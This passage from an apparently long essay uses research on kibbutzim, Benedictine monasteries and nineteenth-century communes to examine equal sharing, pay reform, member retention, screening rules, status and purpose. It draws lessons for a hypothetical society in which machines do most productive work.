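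Abramitzky concluded in 2007 that wealth mattered more than ideology, because his wealth score alone explained 14 per cent of the variation in equality between kibbutzim and his ideology score only 6 per cent. This is a weak basis for ranking them, because he had to infer ideology from a kibbutz's federation and the parties its members voted for, and a rough measure understates how much a factor explains. Together the two scores explained 17 per cent, so most of the variation had other causes. In the abstract of the published version, *The Limits of Equality* (2008), he no longer ranks the two and writes only that ideology "facilitates income equality".

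Kibbutzim with older members were less likely to keep equal sharing, even though older members lose most when pay depends on work. The likeliest reason is that older members depended on the earnings of the young and were willing to take a smaller share to keep them in the kibbutz.

It is uncertain whether the pay reform kept people from leaving. The few kibbutzim that changed their pay in the mid-1990s lost fewer members afterwards, and in 2002 a member of Kibbutz Gesher Haziv told a newspaper that nobody had left since the change began. But kibbutzim that reformed early had often just been through their worst years, so departures might have fallen anyway.

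### The count at the end of 2025

Getz and Goldemberg counted 33 sharing kibbutzim at the end of 2025, 12.5 per cent of all kibbutzim and down from 39 five years earlier. The 33 have an average of 312 members each, or about 10,000 people in all. Four had already voted to become renewing kibbutzim, and eight more had been discussing a change, some of them for years.

The number who actually live by equal sharing is probably lower and will keep falling, because only veterans still share in the seven interwoven kibbutzim, and they may switch to the new rules at any time. Getz and Goldemberg therefore regard the interwoven kibbutz as a long transition to the renewing model. They compare it with an earlier compromise that divided members' income into an equal part and a part based on earnings. About 80 kibbutzim used that arrangement before adopting the full pay reform.

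The series cannot reliably be extended backwards because older counts used other definitions. A classification from the early 2000s also put 39 kibbutzim in its "full-sharing" category, but it had separate categories for kibbutzim that varied pay only a little, left out about 40 that had not yet decided, and predated the interwoven category. The matching figures are therefore not evidence that nothing changed for nearly two decades.

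Comparing the federations within each count is safer. By the end of 2025 the old Artzi federation's advantage had almost disappeared, with 11 per cent of its kibbutzim still sharing, against 12 per cent of the Takam's. Stronger socialist belief seems to have delayed the pay reform for some years without preventing it. In the small religious federation 20 per cent still shared, but that is only three kibbutzim, down from six at the beginning of 2020. Religious kibbutzim also largely escaped the debt crisis, so we cannot use their record to separate the effect of faith from that of money.

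### How members' politics changed

Kibbutz members had long voted for the left, giving its parties over 90 per cent of their votes before the crisis. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Labor Market Liberalization on Political Behavior*, studied whether paying members according to their earnings changed this. They compared 61 kibbutzim that adopted the pay reform in the year before a national election with 59 that adopted it in the year after. Members of the first group voted less for the left and more for the centre and right, but only in kibbutzim belonging to the Takam federation.

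About 14,600 answers to yearly surveys between 1993 and 2011 show that, after the reform, members were more in favour of paying people different wages and less in favour of owning the means of production jointly. But they also became more supportive of the safety net for weak members, and their belief in "from each according to his ability, to each according to his needs" did not change. Older and less educated members also moved towards supporting market pay, even though it put them near the bottom of the new income scale.

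Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a kibbutz could reform only after three quarters of the voters supported it. Opinions began to shift about two years before the reform, when the debates started. Abramitzky and colleagues count this shift as part of the reform's effect, but members who had changed their minds for other reasons may have started the debates. Their better evidence is that opinions shifted further once the new pay was in force. Three or four years after the early reforms of 1998 and 1999, support for market pay was as much as 1.4 points higher on a five-point scale in the reformed kibbutzim than in those that had not yet reformed. The gap closed when the others reformed too.

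The 2025 paper, which replaces the earlier one, puts more weight on the debt crisis and compares the hardest-hit kibbutzim with those that escaped it. After the crisis, the left's share of the vote was about 5 or 6 percentage points lower in the hardest-hit kibbutzim. The right's share roughly doubled from about 3 per cent, although part of that rise reflects a general drift to the right. The effect lasted more than twenty years. Abramitzky and colleagues roughly estimate that the pay reform accounts for only 11 to 16 per cent of it.

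In market economies, people who suffer in a crisis tend to want more redistribution, whereas these kibbutz members wanted less. Abramitzky and colleagues think people blame whatever system they live under. Debt relief restored members' trust in their own leaders but not their belief in equal pay. Members who had always agreed with the right about security may instead have felt free to vote for it once they cared less about socialism. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the surveys asked directly about pay.

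The loans that ruined the kibbutzim had little to do with equal sharing, and many private businesses in Israel went bankrupt at the same time, but members still lost faith in equality. A society that shared the output of machines equally could lose its citizens' support in the same way if the machines failed or someone managed them badly, because people can react like this whether or not they work.

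Members' continued support for the safety net suggests that many of them had valued security more than equality. Braude similarly argues that insurance survived the reforms better than anything else the kibbutz offered, and that a community can provide much of that insurance without equal incomes.

### Leaving when skill earns nothing extra

If AI and robots did nearly all productive work, engineers could gain little more by leaving than dairy workers could. In the invented kibbutz, the engineers' outside wage might fall from 10,000 shekels to whatever income everyone else receives, leaving them no financial reason to go. A brain drain occurs when a community needs skilled workers who can earn more elsewhere, and automation on this scale would remove that condition. A few people whom audiences want to see in person, such as singers and footballers, might still earn much more elsewhere.

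Equal sharing would also lose some of its appeal. The founders of the kibbutzim were insuring themselves against turning out to be poor earners, and nobody would need that insurance if earnings no longer depended on ability. People would still want protection against illness. But if life outside were equally comfortable, people would join or stay mainly because they liked the place, and *b* would determine most choices.

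The same inequality applies to people who owned the machines, but *w* would then be the income they could get from whatever they can take with them. In the earlier example, machines gave each of ten million people 100,000 shekels a year. If one person owned a tenth of those machines and left with them, that person would have 100 billion shekels a year. A swimming pool and old friends might make up the 3,000 shekels between an engineer's wage and an equal share, but nothing a community offers would make up a gap of this size. The others' share would fall to about 90,000 shekels each.

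If the machines belonged to everyone, the others would lose nothing when someone left without them. A kibbutz, by contrast, could keep a departing engineer's house but not the engineer's training. A court can take a data centre from its owner. A data centre is also hard to move because it needs land and a power supply, but its owner can sell it and build the next one abroad. Software and shares are even easier to move across borders.

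The kibbutz therefore offers a partial answer, which is to pool property first and let people leave later. This worked because the founders were young, had little to give up, and agreed to share before they knew who would do well. Someone who already owns a tenth of the machines knows exactly how much they would lose by sharing equally, and would hardly join voluntarily. So a society that wanted to share the income from machines would have to settle who owned them before fortunes formed, or take them afterwards by taxation or law. Abramitzky's model assumes that people join voluntarily, so it doesn't cover how owners would respond to having their machines taken.

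## Choosing, binding and raising members

A community that chooses its members carefully will have fewer departures. It then has to turn people who like its principles into members who will still be sharing the chores thirty years later. Finally, it has to win over their children, who did not choose to join.

### Years of trial

In chapter 58 of his Rule, Benedict told his monks not to let newcomers in easily. A man who wanted to join had to keep knocking for four or five days while the monks put him off. He then spent a few days in the guest quarters and a year on probation as a novice. During that year the monks read him the whole Rule three times. He could leave whenever he liked before taking his vows, but not afterwards. He gave away everything he owned, and the monks kept his old clothes in the wardrobe so that he would not leave in the monastery's clothes if he ever ran off.

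Benedictines today take more than four years to admit a full member. According to Rost and colleagues, a candidate first lives in the monastery for a few months, whatever his qualifications. He then spends a year as a novice and three years under temporary vows while he trains or studies, before taking solemn vows, which bind both him and the monastery permanently. The other monks have to approve him along the way. Many candidates probably rule themselves out in the first few months, once they have experienced praying before dawn every day with the same people. Living with a candidate also helps the monks notice faults, such as a bad temper, that are hard to hide at close quarters.

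A kibbutz applicant lived and worked there as a candidate, usually for a year or more, before the general assembly voted on admission. New members could still leave, but the kibbutz hardly ever expelled anyone, so the vote committed the kibbutz more than the member. A long trial was worthwhile because a bad choice was hard to reverse. People who had grown up on the kibbutz also had to apply for membership as adults, but an assembly was unlikely to reject a neighbour's child.

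### Kanter's thirty communes

In her 1972 book *Commitment and Community*, the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied what kept members committed by comparing thirty American communes from before the Civil War. She counted a commune as successful if it lasted at least 25 years, about a generation. Nine did, including the Shakers, the Harmony Society, Amana and Oneida.

Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, distinguished three kinds of commitment: to staying in the group, to the other members and to the group's authority. Two processes supported each kind.

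| Process | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Staying | Shaker celibacy |
| Investment | Staying | Harmonists signing over their property |
| Renunciation | Attachment to the group | Oneida's ban on exclusive couples |
| Communion | Attachment to the group | Amana's shared kitchens and frequent services |
| Mortification | Accepting authority | "Mutual criticism" at Oneida, where a member listened in silence to a list of their faults |
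| Surrender (later "transcendence") | Accepting authority | The Harmonists' belief that George Rapp was a prophet |

Investment, like the common property of the kibbutz, binds members by giving them more to lose if they leave. Sacrifice is more psychological, because someone who has given up marriage for a community has a strong motive to believe the sacrifice was worth it. Kanter found that communes that lasted had generally used more of these practices than those that failed.

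This does not establish that the practices made them last. A commune that broke up after eighteen months had little time to adopt any, while the Harmony Society adopted celibacy only some time after it began. The anthropologist Jonathan Andelson pointed out that Kanter coded a commune as celibate if it had practised celibacy at any point, and objected that a count of practices does not measure how strong each one is (summarised in Rubin, Willis and Ludwig 2019, *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities*). Every commune in her sample that reached 25 years was also religious, so her comparison can hardly separate the effect of the practices from that of religion. When the sociologist John Hall reanalysed her data, he found that a common ethnic background and a shared belief in otherworldly powers were associated with commitment.

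### How a useless rule can help

The economist Laurence Iannaccone proposed a different explanation, that strict groups might do well because strictness keeps out the half-hearted. Suppose that life in a commune is worth 3,000 dollars a year more than life outside if all the members do their share, but only 1,500 if half of them are half-hearted. The commune then requires everyone to pray for two hours a day. Believers rather like praying, so they would give up only 500 dollars a year to avoid it, while the half-hearted find it boring and would give up 3,500. The half-hearted stay away, since joining would leave them the equivalent of 500 dollars worse off. Membership is then worth 2,500 dollars a year to each believer instead of 1,500, even if the prayers achieve nothing else.

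The rule works because it is a greater burden on the half-hearted than on believers. An entrance fee of 3,500 dollars would have kept out believers as well.

Screening explains who joins, but not why some members cooperate more than others afterwards. The anthropologist William Irons suggested that demanding rituals also signal commitment. A member who attends every service gives up time that a less committed person would rather spend on something else, so the others have some reason to trust that member with the group's money. This works only if other people see who attends.

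### Eighty-three communes

If the theory is right, communes that demanded more of their members should have lasted longer. Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested this on 83 nineteenth-century American communes, using historical records to find out what each one required or forbade. The demands included giving up alcohol, wearing prescribed clothing, handing over possessions and limiting contact with outsiders. They also examined whether religion affected the result.

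Researchers usually describe survival in terms of the risk of closing each year. An earlier count of 143 communes, by Karen and Edward Stephan, found that 63 per cent of religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17 per cent of secular ones. If the risk was the same every year, about 4.5 per cent of surviving religious communes and 16 per cent of surviving secular ones closed each year. Demanding requirements for members may explain some of this large gap.

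Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but among secular communes, demanding more made no clear difference. Sosis and Bressler argue that this is because nobody can check the beliefs behind a religious rule. Members can't test a ban on coffee if the reason is that God dislikes it, but if the ban is meant to make people work better, they can watch one another work and judge whether it does. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge similarly argue that a religious commune can promise a better life after death, while a secular one has to provide it now.

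This is plausible, but secular communes also tended to demand less of their members, which makes an effect harder to detect. Religious communes often also had a shared language and an accepted prophet, and the stricter ones may have had more of both.

Many Catholic religious orders relaxed their rules on dress and daily routine after the Second Vatican Council of the 1960s, and their membership then fell rapidly. The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society reports several studies that attribute the decline to changes in the practices that had long kept members committed. But in those decades women also gained access to careers that had once been hard to pursue outside a convent, so leaving became easier at the same time as the rules loosened.

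### The envelope game

Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, measured cooperation directly through a game played for money. They recruited 558 members of seven religious and 11 secular kibbutzim, choosing secular kibbutzim that resembled the religious ones in size, age, wealth and degree of sharing. Each participant played once, at home, with an anonymous member of the same kibbutz.

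The two players shared an envelope containing 100 shekels, then worth about 25 dollars, and each decided privately how much to take. If they took more than 100 between them, both got nothing. Otherwise they kept what they had taken, and the researchers increased the remainder by half and divided it equally. A player who took *x* while the other took *z* therefore received

*x* + 0.75 × (100 − *x* − *z*)

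Each extra shekel a player takes, up to the limit, gains that player 25 agorot and costs the other 75. Each ends up with 75 shekels if both take nothing, but only 50 if both take 50. The amount left in the envelope therefore measures how far people will hold back for the sake of a neighbour they cannot identify.

| Group | Average amount taken (shekels) |
|---|---|
| Religious men who attended synagogue daily | 27.2 |
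| Other religious men | 33.1 |
| Religious women | 33.7 |
| Secular men | 30.1 |
| Secular women | 30.5 |

Members of religious kibbutzim took about 32 shekels on average, against 30 for members of secular ones, so belonging to a religious community did not by itself make people more cooperative in this game. But the men who prayed together every day took the least. Orthodox Judaism obliges men but not women to pray in a group, and among the women, synagogue attendance was unrelated to the amount taken. That fits the signalling theory, because people infer little from a woman's absence. The test is weak, though, because only five of the 102 women who answered attended several times a week or more.

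Ruffle and Sosis also estimate that religious men took about 11 shekels less than secular men, after adjusting for other differences. The two groups' raw averages were almost the same, at 29.9 and 30.1 shekels. The estimated gap is larger because it adjusts separately for habits such as eating in the dining hall, which were associated with taking less on secular kibbutzim.

The published version of *Does It Pay To Pray?* leaves open whether prayer makes men more cooperative or generous men are more willing to go to synagogue. Sosis and Ruffle (2004), in *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation*, suggest that shared ritual helps people to internalise their group's ideals. On secular kibbutzim, each weekly meal in the dining hall was associated with taking about 0.28 shekels less. Someone who ate there fourteen times a week would take almost four shekels less than someone who never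 did, though sociable people may both eat with others more and share more.

### Is lasting the same as succeeding?

Communes that demand a lot may differ from others in wealth, size or age. Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, tried to allow for such differences. They checked which of 454 communes in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. The survival rate was 86 per cent for religious communes and 78 per cent for the others. Once they controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other factors, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Neither did joining fees or income sharing. Larger and older communes, and those that owned their land, were more likely to survive.

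This is weaker evidence against the theory than it sounds. The main analysis still estimated that religious communes had about one and a half times the odds of surviving, and communes with a joining fee about twice the odds. Missing data had cut that analysis to 233 communes, too few to tell whether these differences were due to chance. The directory also left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are among the strictest communities.

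A more basic objection is that a commune's lifespan does not show how well it served its members, who may be miserable in one that lasts a century or get what they wanted from one that closes after five years. Rubin and colleagues therefore surveyed living communities and measured success by satisfaction with decision-making. They received 215 usable responses, mostly from one representative per community. The number of membership requirements, such as contracts, vows or abstinence, had no relation to satisfaction. Communities whose members had an equal say, with no leaders, scored about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale.

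Satisfaction is also a flawed measure, because a spokesperson may flatter the community and people who hated the meetings may have left. Few of these communities made the severe demands that Kanter had studied, so the survey could not show the effects of such demands. Longevity can at least be checked against records, and a commune that closes after five years closes too soon to show whether it can replace its founders. A society has to be able to replace its founders, though someone who spent two happy years in a commune may not care whether it could.

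### The children's houses

Unsurprisingly, the kibbutz-born were less committed than the founders in the survey that Leviatan cites. The founders had left their parents and their countries to live this way, and many who disliked it had gone home early. Their children had given up nothing to be there, and by the time they grew up, Israel existed and the kibbutz had a proper dining hall, so the work no longer felt like founding a country or a community.

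Some decline would be likely even if nothing had changed. Suppose enthusiasm for communal life follows a bell curve, as height does, and children are on average half as far from the population average as their parents. If the founders were keener than 98 per cent of the population, their children would on average be keener than about 84 per cent and their grandchildren than about 69 per cent.

The envelope game hints at the same thing. On religious kibbutzim, people who had lived there all their lives took about eight shekels more than new arrivals, after allowing for other differences. Ruffle and Sosis suggest that idealism fades with time, but the new arrivals had also chosen the kibbutz recently. This difference did not appear among men who prayed daily or on secular kibbutzim.

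On most kibbutzim, children lived from infancy in a children's house with others their age, under a trained caregiver. They saw their parents for a few hours in the late afternoon and went back to the children's house to sleep. The founders meant this to free women for other work, stop families from passing on privileges and attach children to the group. In the poor early years, it also gave the children the best building and the best food.

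Raising children communally did not reliably produce committed members, and many women who had grown up in the children's houses wanted their own children at home at night. Most kibbutzim gave up communal sleeping in the 1970s and 1980s, and the last did so in the 1990s. Bigger flats made the change possible, and parents had good reason to want it. In a 1994 study, the psychologist Abraham Sagi and colleagues found that 48 per cent of infants who slept in children's houses were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 80 per cent of kibbutz infants who slept at home. Both groups spent their days in similar communal care, so sleeping away from their parents probably caused the difference.

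### How the Hutterites keep their young

By most estimates, about half of the people who grew up on a kibbutz eventually left. Most of the children the Shakers took in left when they came of age. Hutterite colonies have kept far more. Mid-twentieth-century researchers found that very few members left for good. Departures have become more common since, but many of the young men who leave come back.

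Hutterite children live with their parents but spend much of the day with other children. They start at the colony's kindergarten at about three and later attend a school on the colony, where a Hutterite teacher adds lessons in German and religion. At fifteen they begin to work and eat with the adults. They ask for baptism only in their twenties, and they cannot marry without it. So the Hutterites, unlike the kibbutzim, make people born in the community go through something like a novitiate, at an age when wanting to marry gives them a strong reason to finish it.

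Hutterite colonies also make the outside world hard to enter. Schooling traditionally ended at about fifteen, whereas kibbutz children finished school and served in the army with other Israelis. Hutterites who leave also take almost nothing with them. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada held that men expelled by a Manitoba colony for joining another church had no claim to its property. The Hutterites' success is therefore poor evidence of how many members would stay if leaving were easy.

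### Citizens by birth

A country can test immigrants and make them swear an oath, but it cannot admit its own children on a trial basis or expel adults for lack of enthusiasm. Most people in a society supported by machines would be born into it, as second-generation kibbutz members were, so that generation is a better guide to their behaviour than the founders are.

Even the figures for the second generation overstate its commitment, because they mostly leave out those who moved to town. If, for example, half of the kibbutz-born stayed and three quarters of them were highly committed, compared with a fifth of those who left, just under 50 per cent of the whole generation would be highly committed. A country whose citizens had nowhere else to go would also have to govern the kind of people who leave a kibbutz.

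Kibbutz members did not show the same restraint toward city residents. In an earlier study with the same envelope game, they took about 35 shekels when the other player came from a city, as much as city residents took from one another. Any effect that screening and shared meals had on them did not extend to strangers, who make up nearly everyone in a society of millions.

Smaller groups within a rich society could still choose their members, but some of the old tests would become easier to pass. A nineteenth-century farmer who prayed for two hours a day gave up two hours of work. If nobody needed to work, members would give up only leisure, and a bored person might join for the company. Having to be celibate or give up a favourite technology would still put off the half-hearted, so communities that wanted to remain selective would probably have to rely more on such demands.

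## Status where everyone has the same income

Members of early kibbutzim all drew the same allowance, but in 1951 the sociologist Eva Rosenfeld argued that they were still socially stratified. Her upper stratum consisted mainly of veterans who managed the farm or represented the kibbutz outside, and the founders who were active in national organisations formed a sort of aristocracy. Other members esteemed the upper stratum and gave its opinions more weight. Its material privileges were small, such as an earlier turn for a better room and the trips to town that came with certain posts.

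Rosenfeld did not regard the veterans as a class. They owned no more of the farm than the milkers did, received no extra allowance for managing it and could not pass their position on to their children, who grew up in the same children's houses as everyone else's. But their standing could help them rise in national politics. Bowes cites an estimate that the kibbutz movement supplied a fifth of the people who held high political office in Israel between 1948 and 1967.

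### Strata or classes?

In *De Israëlische kibboets*, a Dutch survey of the research from the late 1950s, Ellemers reports that many members were startled to learn that their classless society had social strata. By then Richard Schwartz and Yonina Talmon had complicated Rosenfeld's picture. They found that members differed in several respects at once, so there was no simple division between an elite and the rank and file. A founder who had never held office might rank high in one respect and low in another, and so might a young farm manager who was not well liked.

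Eliezer Ben-Rafael took this further in a 1988 book on status in the kibbutz. According to *Kibbutz conflict*, Bentley's review for a socialist magazine, Ben-Rafael divided status into prestige, which consisted of esteem and sympathy, and power, which consisted of influence, authority and independence. By this definition, a popular nurse could have plenty of prestige but no say over the budget. Members elected their top executives every two or three years, but the posts often went only to people with specialist skills.

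In the 1990s some researchers began to argue that classes were forming on kibbutzim. One of them, at the University of Haifa, used "class" in Max Weber's sense, to mean a group of people whose prospects in life depend on their property and their position in the labour market. Members who shared equally could not belong to different classes in this sense, even if some were more esteemed than others. But his analysis covered everyone who took part in kibbutz life, including hired workers. Hired workers rose from 31 to 52 per cent of the workforce in kibbutz industry between 1990 and 1995. On one kibbutz he studied, members filled just under half of all jobs but held most of the managerial jobs in the factory. The hired workers owned no part of the kibbutz, and members seldom made friends with them.

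This is hard to dispute, but it was nearly as true of kibbutz factories in the late 1960s. Earlier researchers reached a different answer largely because they studied only members.

The evidence for classes among the members themselves is weaker. Members had started to call a "coordinator" a "manager" and the farm a "business". In the largest federation, support for giving office-holders material rewards rose from 25 per cent in 1989 to 51 per cent in 1996. But people can adopt new words without changing much else, and a member may want to pay managers more without belonging to a managerial class. As long as a kibbutz shared income equally, a manager who lost the post kept the same allowance and vote.

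### Rank by the hour of arrival

Benedict tried to prevent rivalry by fixing monks' ranks in advance. Under chapter 63 of his Rule, a monk who arrived at the monastery at the second hour of the day ranked below one who had arrived at the first, whatever their ages or former positions. This order applied at communion and in choir. A junior monk gave up his seat to a senior one and asked for his blessing. He could not overtake a senior monk by working harder or praying longer, and normally moved up only when someone above him died or left.

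However, the abbot could make exceptions by promoting a monk for merit or demoting him for misconduct, so monks still had a reason to compete for his good opinion. Benedict also distrusted skill as a source of rank. If a craftsman grew proud because his work earned money for the monastery, the abbot was to take him off it until he had humbled himself (chapter 57). On a kibbutz, by contrast, running a profitable branch was one of the surest ways to win esteem.

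Few monks were priests in Benedict's time, and a priest who joined was ranked by date of entry like everyone else, except at the altar or if the abbot promoted him. Over the following centuries it became normal for choir monks to be priests. Once the Cistercians had both lay brothers and choir monks, date of entry settled rank only within each group, and a lay brother of forty years' standing ranked below a choir monk who had just taken his vows. The lay brother could never become a choir monk, and the order forbade him to own a book or learn more than a few prayers by heart. In 1188 it ruled that noblemen who joined should become monks rather than lay brothers. Benedict had told abbots not to put a freeborn man above a former slave because of his birth, but birth now helped to decide which group a man entered.

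The distinction between choir monks and lay brothers lasted for more than six centuries after the lay brothers' revolts. Most orders gave lay brothers a vote and a place in choir only after the Second Vatican Council.

In large abbeys, monks also gained rank by holding office. The sacrist looked after the church and the almoner gave to the poor. Each often had his own rents, servants and accounts, as well as business that excused him from some services. An official might stand in choir below a monk who had entered earlier and controlled nothing, yet have jobs and favours to give outside the church. Date of entry therefore had much more influence on a monk's place in ceremonies than on his control of money.

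### No heroes at Twin Oaks

Twin Oaks tried to do without rank. Its early code of behaviour barred members from using titles, discussing seniority or boasting about their achievements. Rules like these can stop people from showing off, but members will still notice who everyone relies on for skills such as repairing the well pump.

They also take away one of the few rewards a community without wages can offer. Neither kibbutz managers nor Twin Oaks managers got extra money for the job, but only the kibbutz managers could expect some honour for doing it well. This may partly explain Twin Oaks's shortage of willing managers, though long meetings and constant criticism would put many people off anyway.

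### Women's work

The kibbutzim promised women equality and largely provided it in money. According to *Women in the Changing World of the Kibbutz* (Palgi, 1997), women received the same personal allowance and pension rights as men, and a somewhat larger allowance for clothes and shoes. Single mothers were in no danger of poverty. Most kibbutzim still worked this way when Palgi was writing.

About three quarters of kibbutz women worked in education and services, while three quarters of men worked in branches that sold their products outside the kibbutz. Although nobody received a wage, everyone knew who brought in money, and members still ranked one another partly by how much they earned for the kibbutz. Women knew that their occupations carried less prestige than men's.

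Kibbutz women served on junior committees at least as often as men but were less likely to hold senior posts. In the mid-1990s, 9 per cent of men held senior posts, compared with 2 per cent of women. Women ran the education and health committees, while men ran the economy. Many kibbutzim elected a man and a woman together as secretaries, the officers who led the community's day-to-day affairs. This led people to think that most secretaries were women, although the figure was 38 per cent.

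Among people up to age 65, 69 per cent of women had at least thirteen years of education, compared with 61 per cent of men, so lack of schooling does not explain the gap. Choice of subject may explain some of it, because men more often studied economics and technical subjects. Daily routines mattered too. Men left early for the fields or the factory, so once children slept at home, their mothers usually got them up and dressed. Women had an hour off work each day for housework, which helped them but also reinforced the view that housework was their responsibility.

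The two largest kibbutz federations set up departments for sexual equality in the early 1980s. These gave women scholarships to study management, and the Kibbutz Artzi decided that men should make up at least 5 per cent of the staff in its children's houses. The departments were among the first the federations cut when the debt crisis came.

Palgi expected the move towards earnings-based pay to bring kibbutz women's position closer to that of other Israeli women. They would have a wider choice of jobs but lose their guaranteed equality of income. Palgi and Orchan (2026) surveyed 1,963 members, candidates for membership and other residents for *Public Opinion Survey in the Kibbutzim in 2026*, five sixths of them in renewing kibbutzim.

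| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have a senior management role at work | 41% | 31% |
| Have an income above 9,000 shekels a month | 58% | 48% |
| Place themselves in a high pay group | 39% | 28% |
| Say their work provides them with a decent living | 64% | 55% |
| Feel they have a strong influence on economic decisions | 16% | 10% |

The income figures include pensions and are not adjusted for hours or occupation, so they do not show that women earned less for the same work. The management figures include jobs outside the kibbutz, so they are not comparable with those from the 1990s, which covered only posts within it. Still, the pattern is largely what Palgi had predicted. Men and women felt equally influential in social decisions and differed only on economic ones.

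Palgi and Orchan found that people in communal kibbutzim did not feel significantly more influential than those in renewing kibbutzim, on either economic or social matters. The wealth of the kibbutz made more difference. In kibbutzim that were doing well, 18 per cent of respondents felt they had a strong influence on economic decisions, compared with 4 per cent in those that were doing badly. Sharing income equally evidently does not make people feel that they share power, although these are respondents' own impressions, and some may underrate the influence they have.

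### When weeding cotton began to pay

Before adopting the full pay reform, some kibbutzim began paying members for extra work but still shared most of their income equally. In 1997 researchers interviewed 33 people about this on three kibbutzim, which they called Noam, Chen and Beit Harakia. Noam paid members 60 shekels for four hours of weeding cotton, once they had done three such shifts unpaid. Field workers were fit and finished their ordinary work soon after noon, so they could earn this money more easily than factory managers, who worked into the evening and were not used to hoeing.

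The first payments therefore went mostly to people below the managers in rank, and the managers felt cheated. At Beit Harakia, managers received an extra 250 shekels a month, while a less qualified member earned 3,000 by advising local farmers on growing cauliflowers. The rules barred managers from such work. Chen let factory and field workers do paid overtime, and managers there envied members with outside jobs, whose employers gave them cars.

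Noam tried to satisfy its managers with a second budget, which gave members points for seniority, responsibility and high outside salaries. In 1996 the members with the most points received 2,000 shekels. Some people thought this restored fairness, while others nicknamed it the "tiebreak" because it was designed to separate people who had been equal. At Chen, managers proposed replacing overtime pay with a tenth of what each member's job would earn outside. The top factory manager would have received about 2,000 shekels a month and an unskilled worker about 300.

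Managers seem to have accepted esteem as their reward as long as nobody else received money. Once the weeders were earning, an unpaid manager could feel that the community valued weeding more than managing. Other members also began to see old duties differently. The nurse at Chen asked for overtime credit for working on Saturdays and sitting on a committee, which members had once regarded as public service. At Beit Harakia, younger members took most of the paid work until the veterans got the kibbutz to count seniority in personal budgets.

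The researchers interpreted the managers' initial patience as a long-term strategy to make inequality acceptable. But the managers may simply have been busy and expected the rules to change without much effort from them. Interviews on three kibbutzim cannot settle which explanation is right. It took strikingly little money to start these arguments, but no one had interviewed the same people before the payments began, so some of the resentment may have been older.

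### Jobs and maturity

In most places, people in higher-ranking jobs also score higher on some psychological tests. Tests of moral development examine how people reason about moral dilemmas, and tests of ego development examine how maturely they understand themselves and others. *Worker equality and adult development* (Snarey and Lydens, 1990) compared kibbutz workers with workers in Israeli cities and in North America. Among the urban Israeli and North American workers, those with more education, a higher-ranking occupation or a higher social class scored higher on both kinds of test. Among kibbutz workers, none of these three measures was significantly associated with the scores.

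However, kibbutz workers who did more complex work scored higher, which was not true in the other groups. Snarey and Lydens take this to mean that kibbutz members held jobs that suited their psychological development without becoming socially unequal. If they are right, the usual link between rank and maturity is partly a product of unequal societies, and a community can give demanding work to the people best able to do it without putting them in a higher class.

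The finding has other possible explanations. Kibbutz members may have differed too little in education and class for those differences to predict much, even if equality had no effect. Complex work may make people more mature, or mature people may be more likely to choose it. The finding is also about members' maturity, not how they regarded one another. A kindergarten teacher could be as mature as the farm manager and still have a less prestigious job.

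### Competing when machines do the work better

People in these communities had equal incomes but still competed for rank through office, reputation and seniority. There is no obvious reason why cheap goods would change that, but some of what gave kibbutz members their standing would be hard to reproduce in a large, automated society.

Work itself was one source of status. The founders almost revered physical labour, so old members lost standing as their strength failed, even though their allowance stayed the same. Kibbutzim had no formal retirement, so old people could go on working, and according to a 1973 study that Bowes mentions, this spared them the isolation of retired people elsewhere. If machines worked better than anyone, the young would be in much the same position as those old members. A light job in the kibbutz workshop might still bring some respect if it produced something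 useful, but perhaps not if a robot could do it much faster.

Senior posts would also be much scarcer in a country than on a kibbutz. If 9 per cent of men and 2 per cent of women on a kibbutz held senior posts, about one member in eighteen had one, and others would have a turn later. Israel's parliament has 120 seats for about ten million people, or one for every 83,000. A country could create more posts by letting towns and neighbourhoods decide more for themselves, but people would want those posts only if the decisions mattered.

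We can only guess what people would compete over instead, but it might be sport, music, looks, gardens or the company of people whom others admire. A contest between humans does not become pointless just because a machine would win it. People still care who is world chess champion, even though a computer beat the champion in 1997. They would surely still compete for office if it gave them control over the machines.

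Having many separate rankings might help. With twenty independent rankings, each person would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of being in the top tenth of at least one, compared with 10 per cent if there were only one ranking. The true figure would be lower, because people who do well at one thing often do well at another, and few have time for twenty.

The position of kibbutz women is a reason for caution about the idea that separate rankings soften competition for status. Women ran their own committees and could build a reputation in education or health without competing against the men who ran the factory. But members of both sexes knew that the factory carried more prestige. Separate rankings can soften competition only if people disagree about which ranking matters most. They would probably agree if one ranking determined who controlled the machines that supplied everyone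 else.

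## Purpose, boredom and well-being

A kibbutz member who ploughed a field in 1940 grew food for the other members, held land for a future Jewish state and kept the same hours as everyone he knew. His day combined useful work, a mission beyond the group and a shared daily order. Most of these communities offered some mixture of the three, which makes it hard to tell which of them gave members a sense of purpose. But in some cases one was weak or missing while others remained. The kibbutzim lost much of their mission in 1948 but their members kept farming, and one desert monk worked full days for years making things nobody had any use for.

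### When the state took over

Before 1948 the Jews of Palestine had no state, and the kibbutzim did part of the work of one. They settled exposed land, and in the late 1930s they often put up a watchtower and stockade in a single day to do it. Members smuggled in immigrants the British would not admit and volunteered for the underground army. According to *The Kibbutz and the State* in the Jewish Review of Books, the new government took over all these tasks after independence. It sent immigrants to the frontier, brought them in legally and conscripted soldiers. Kibbutz members still volunteered for elite units more often than other citizens, but now in the state's army.

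The kibbutzim kept their other aim, to be a model of an equal society. Shlomo Ne'eman, a veteran member, thought this aim could never inspire the same effort. People would do anything for a national cause, he said, but "nowhere does one find such dedication to social goals". Kadish Luz, a labour leader from Degania Bet, spoke of "mission fatigue" after a war that had killed hundreds of young members. By the late 1950s he worried that the public no longer saw any need for the kibbutz way of life, and that members were beginning to doubt it too. A career in science or the army now seemed as valuable to the country as living on a kibbutz.

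David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, offered the kibbutzim a new national task, which was to give jobs to new immigrants. He told parliament in January 1950 that the kibbutzim's failure to help 300,000 of them had shamed him. The movement at first refused. The kibbutzim lost their mission partly because taking on this new one would have broken their rule against hired labour.

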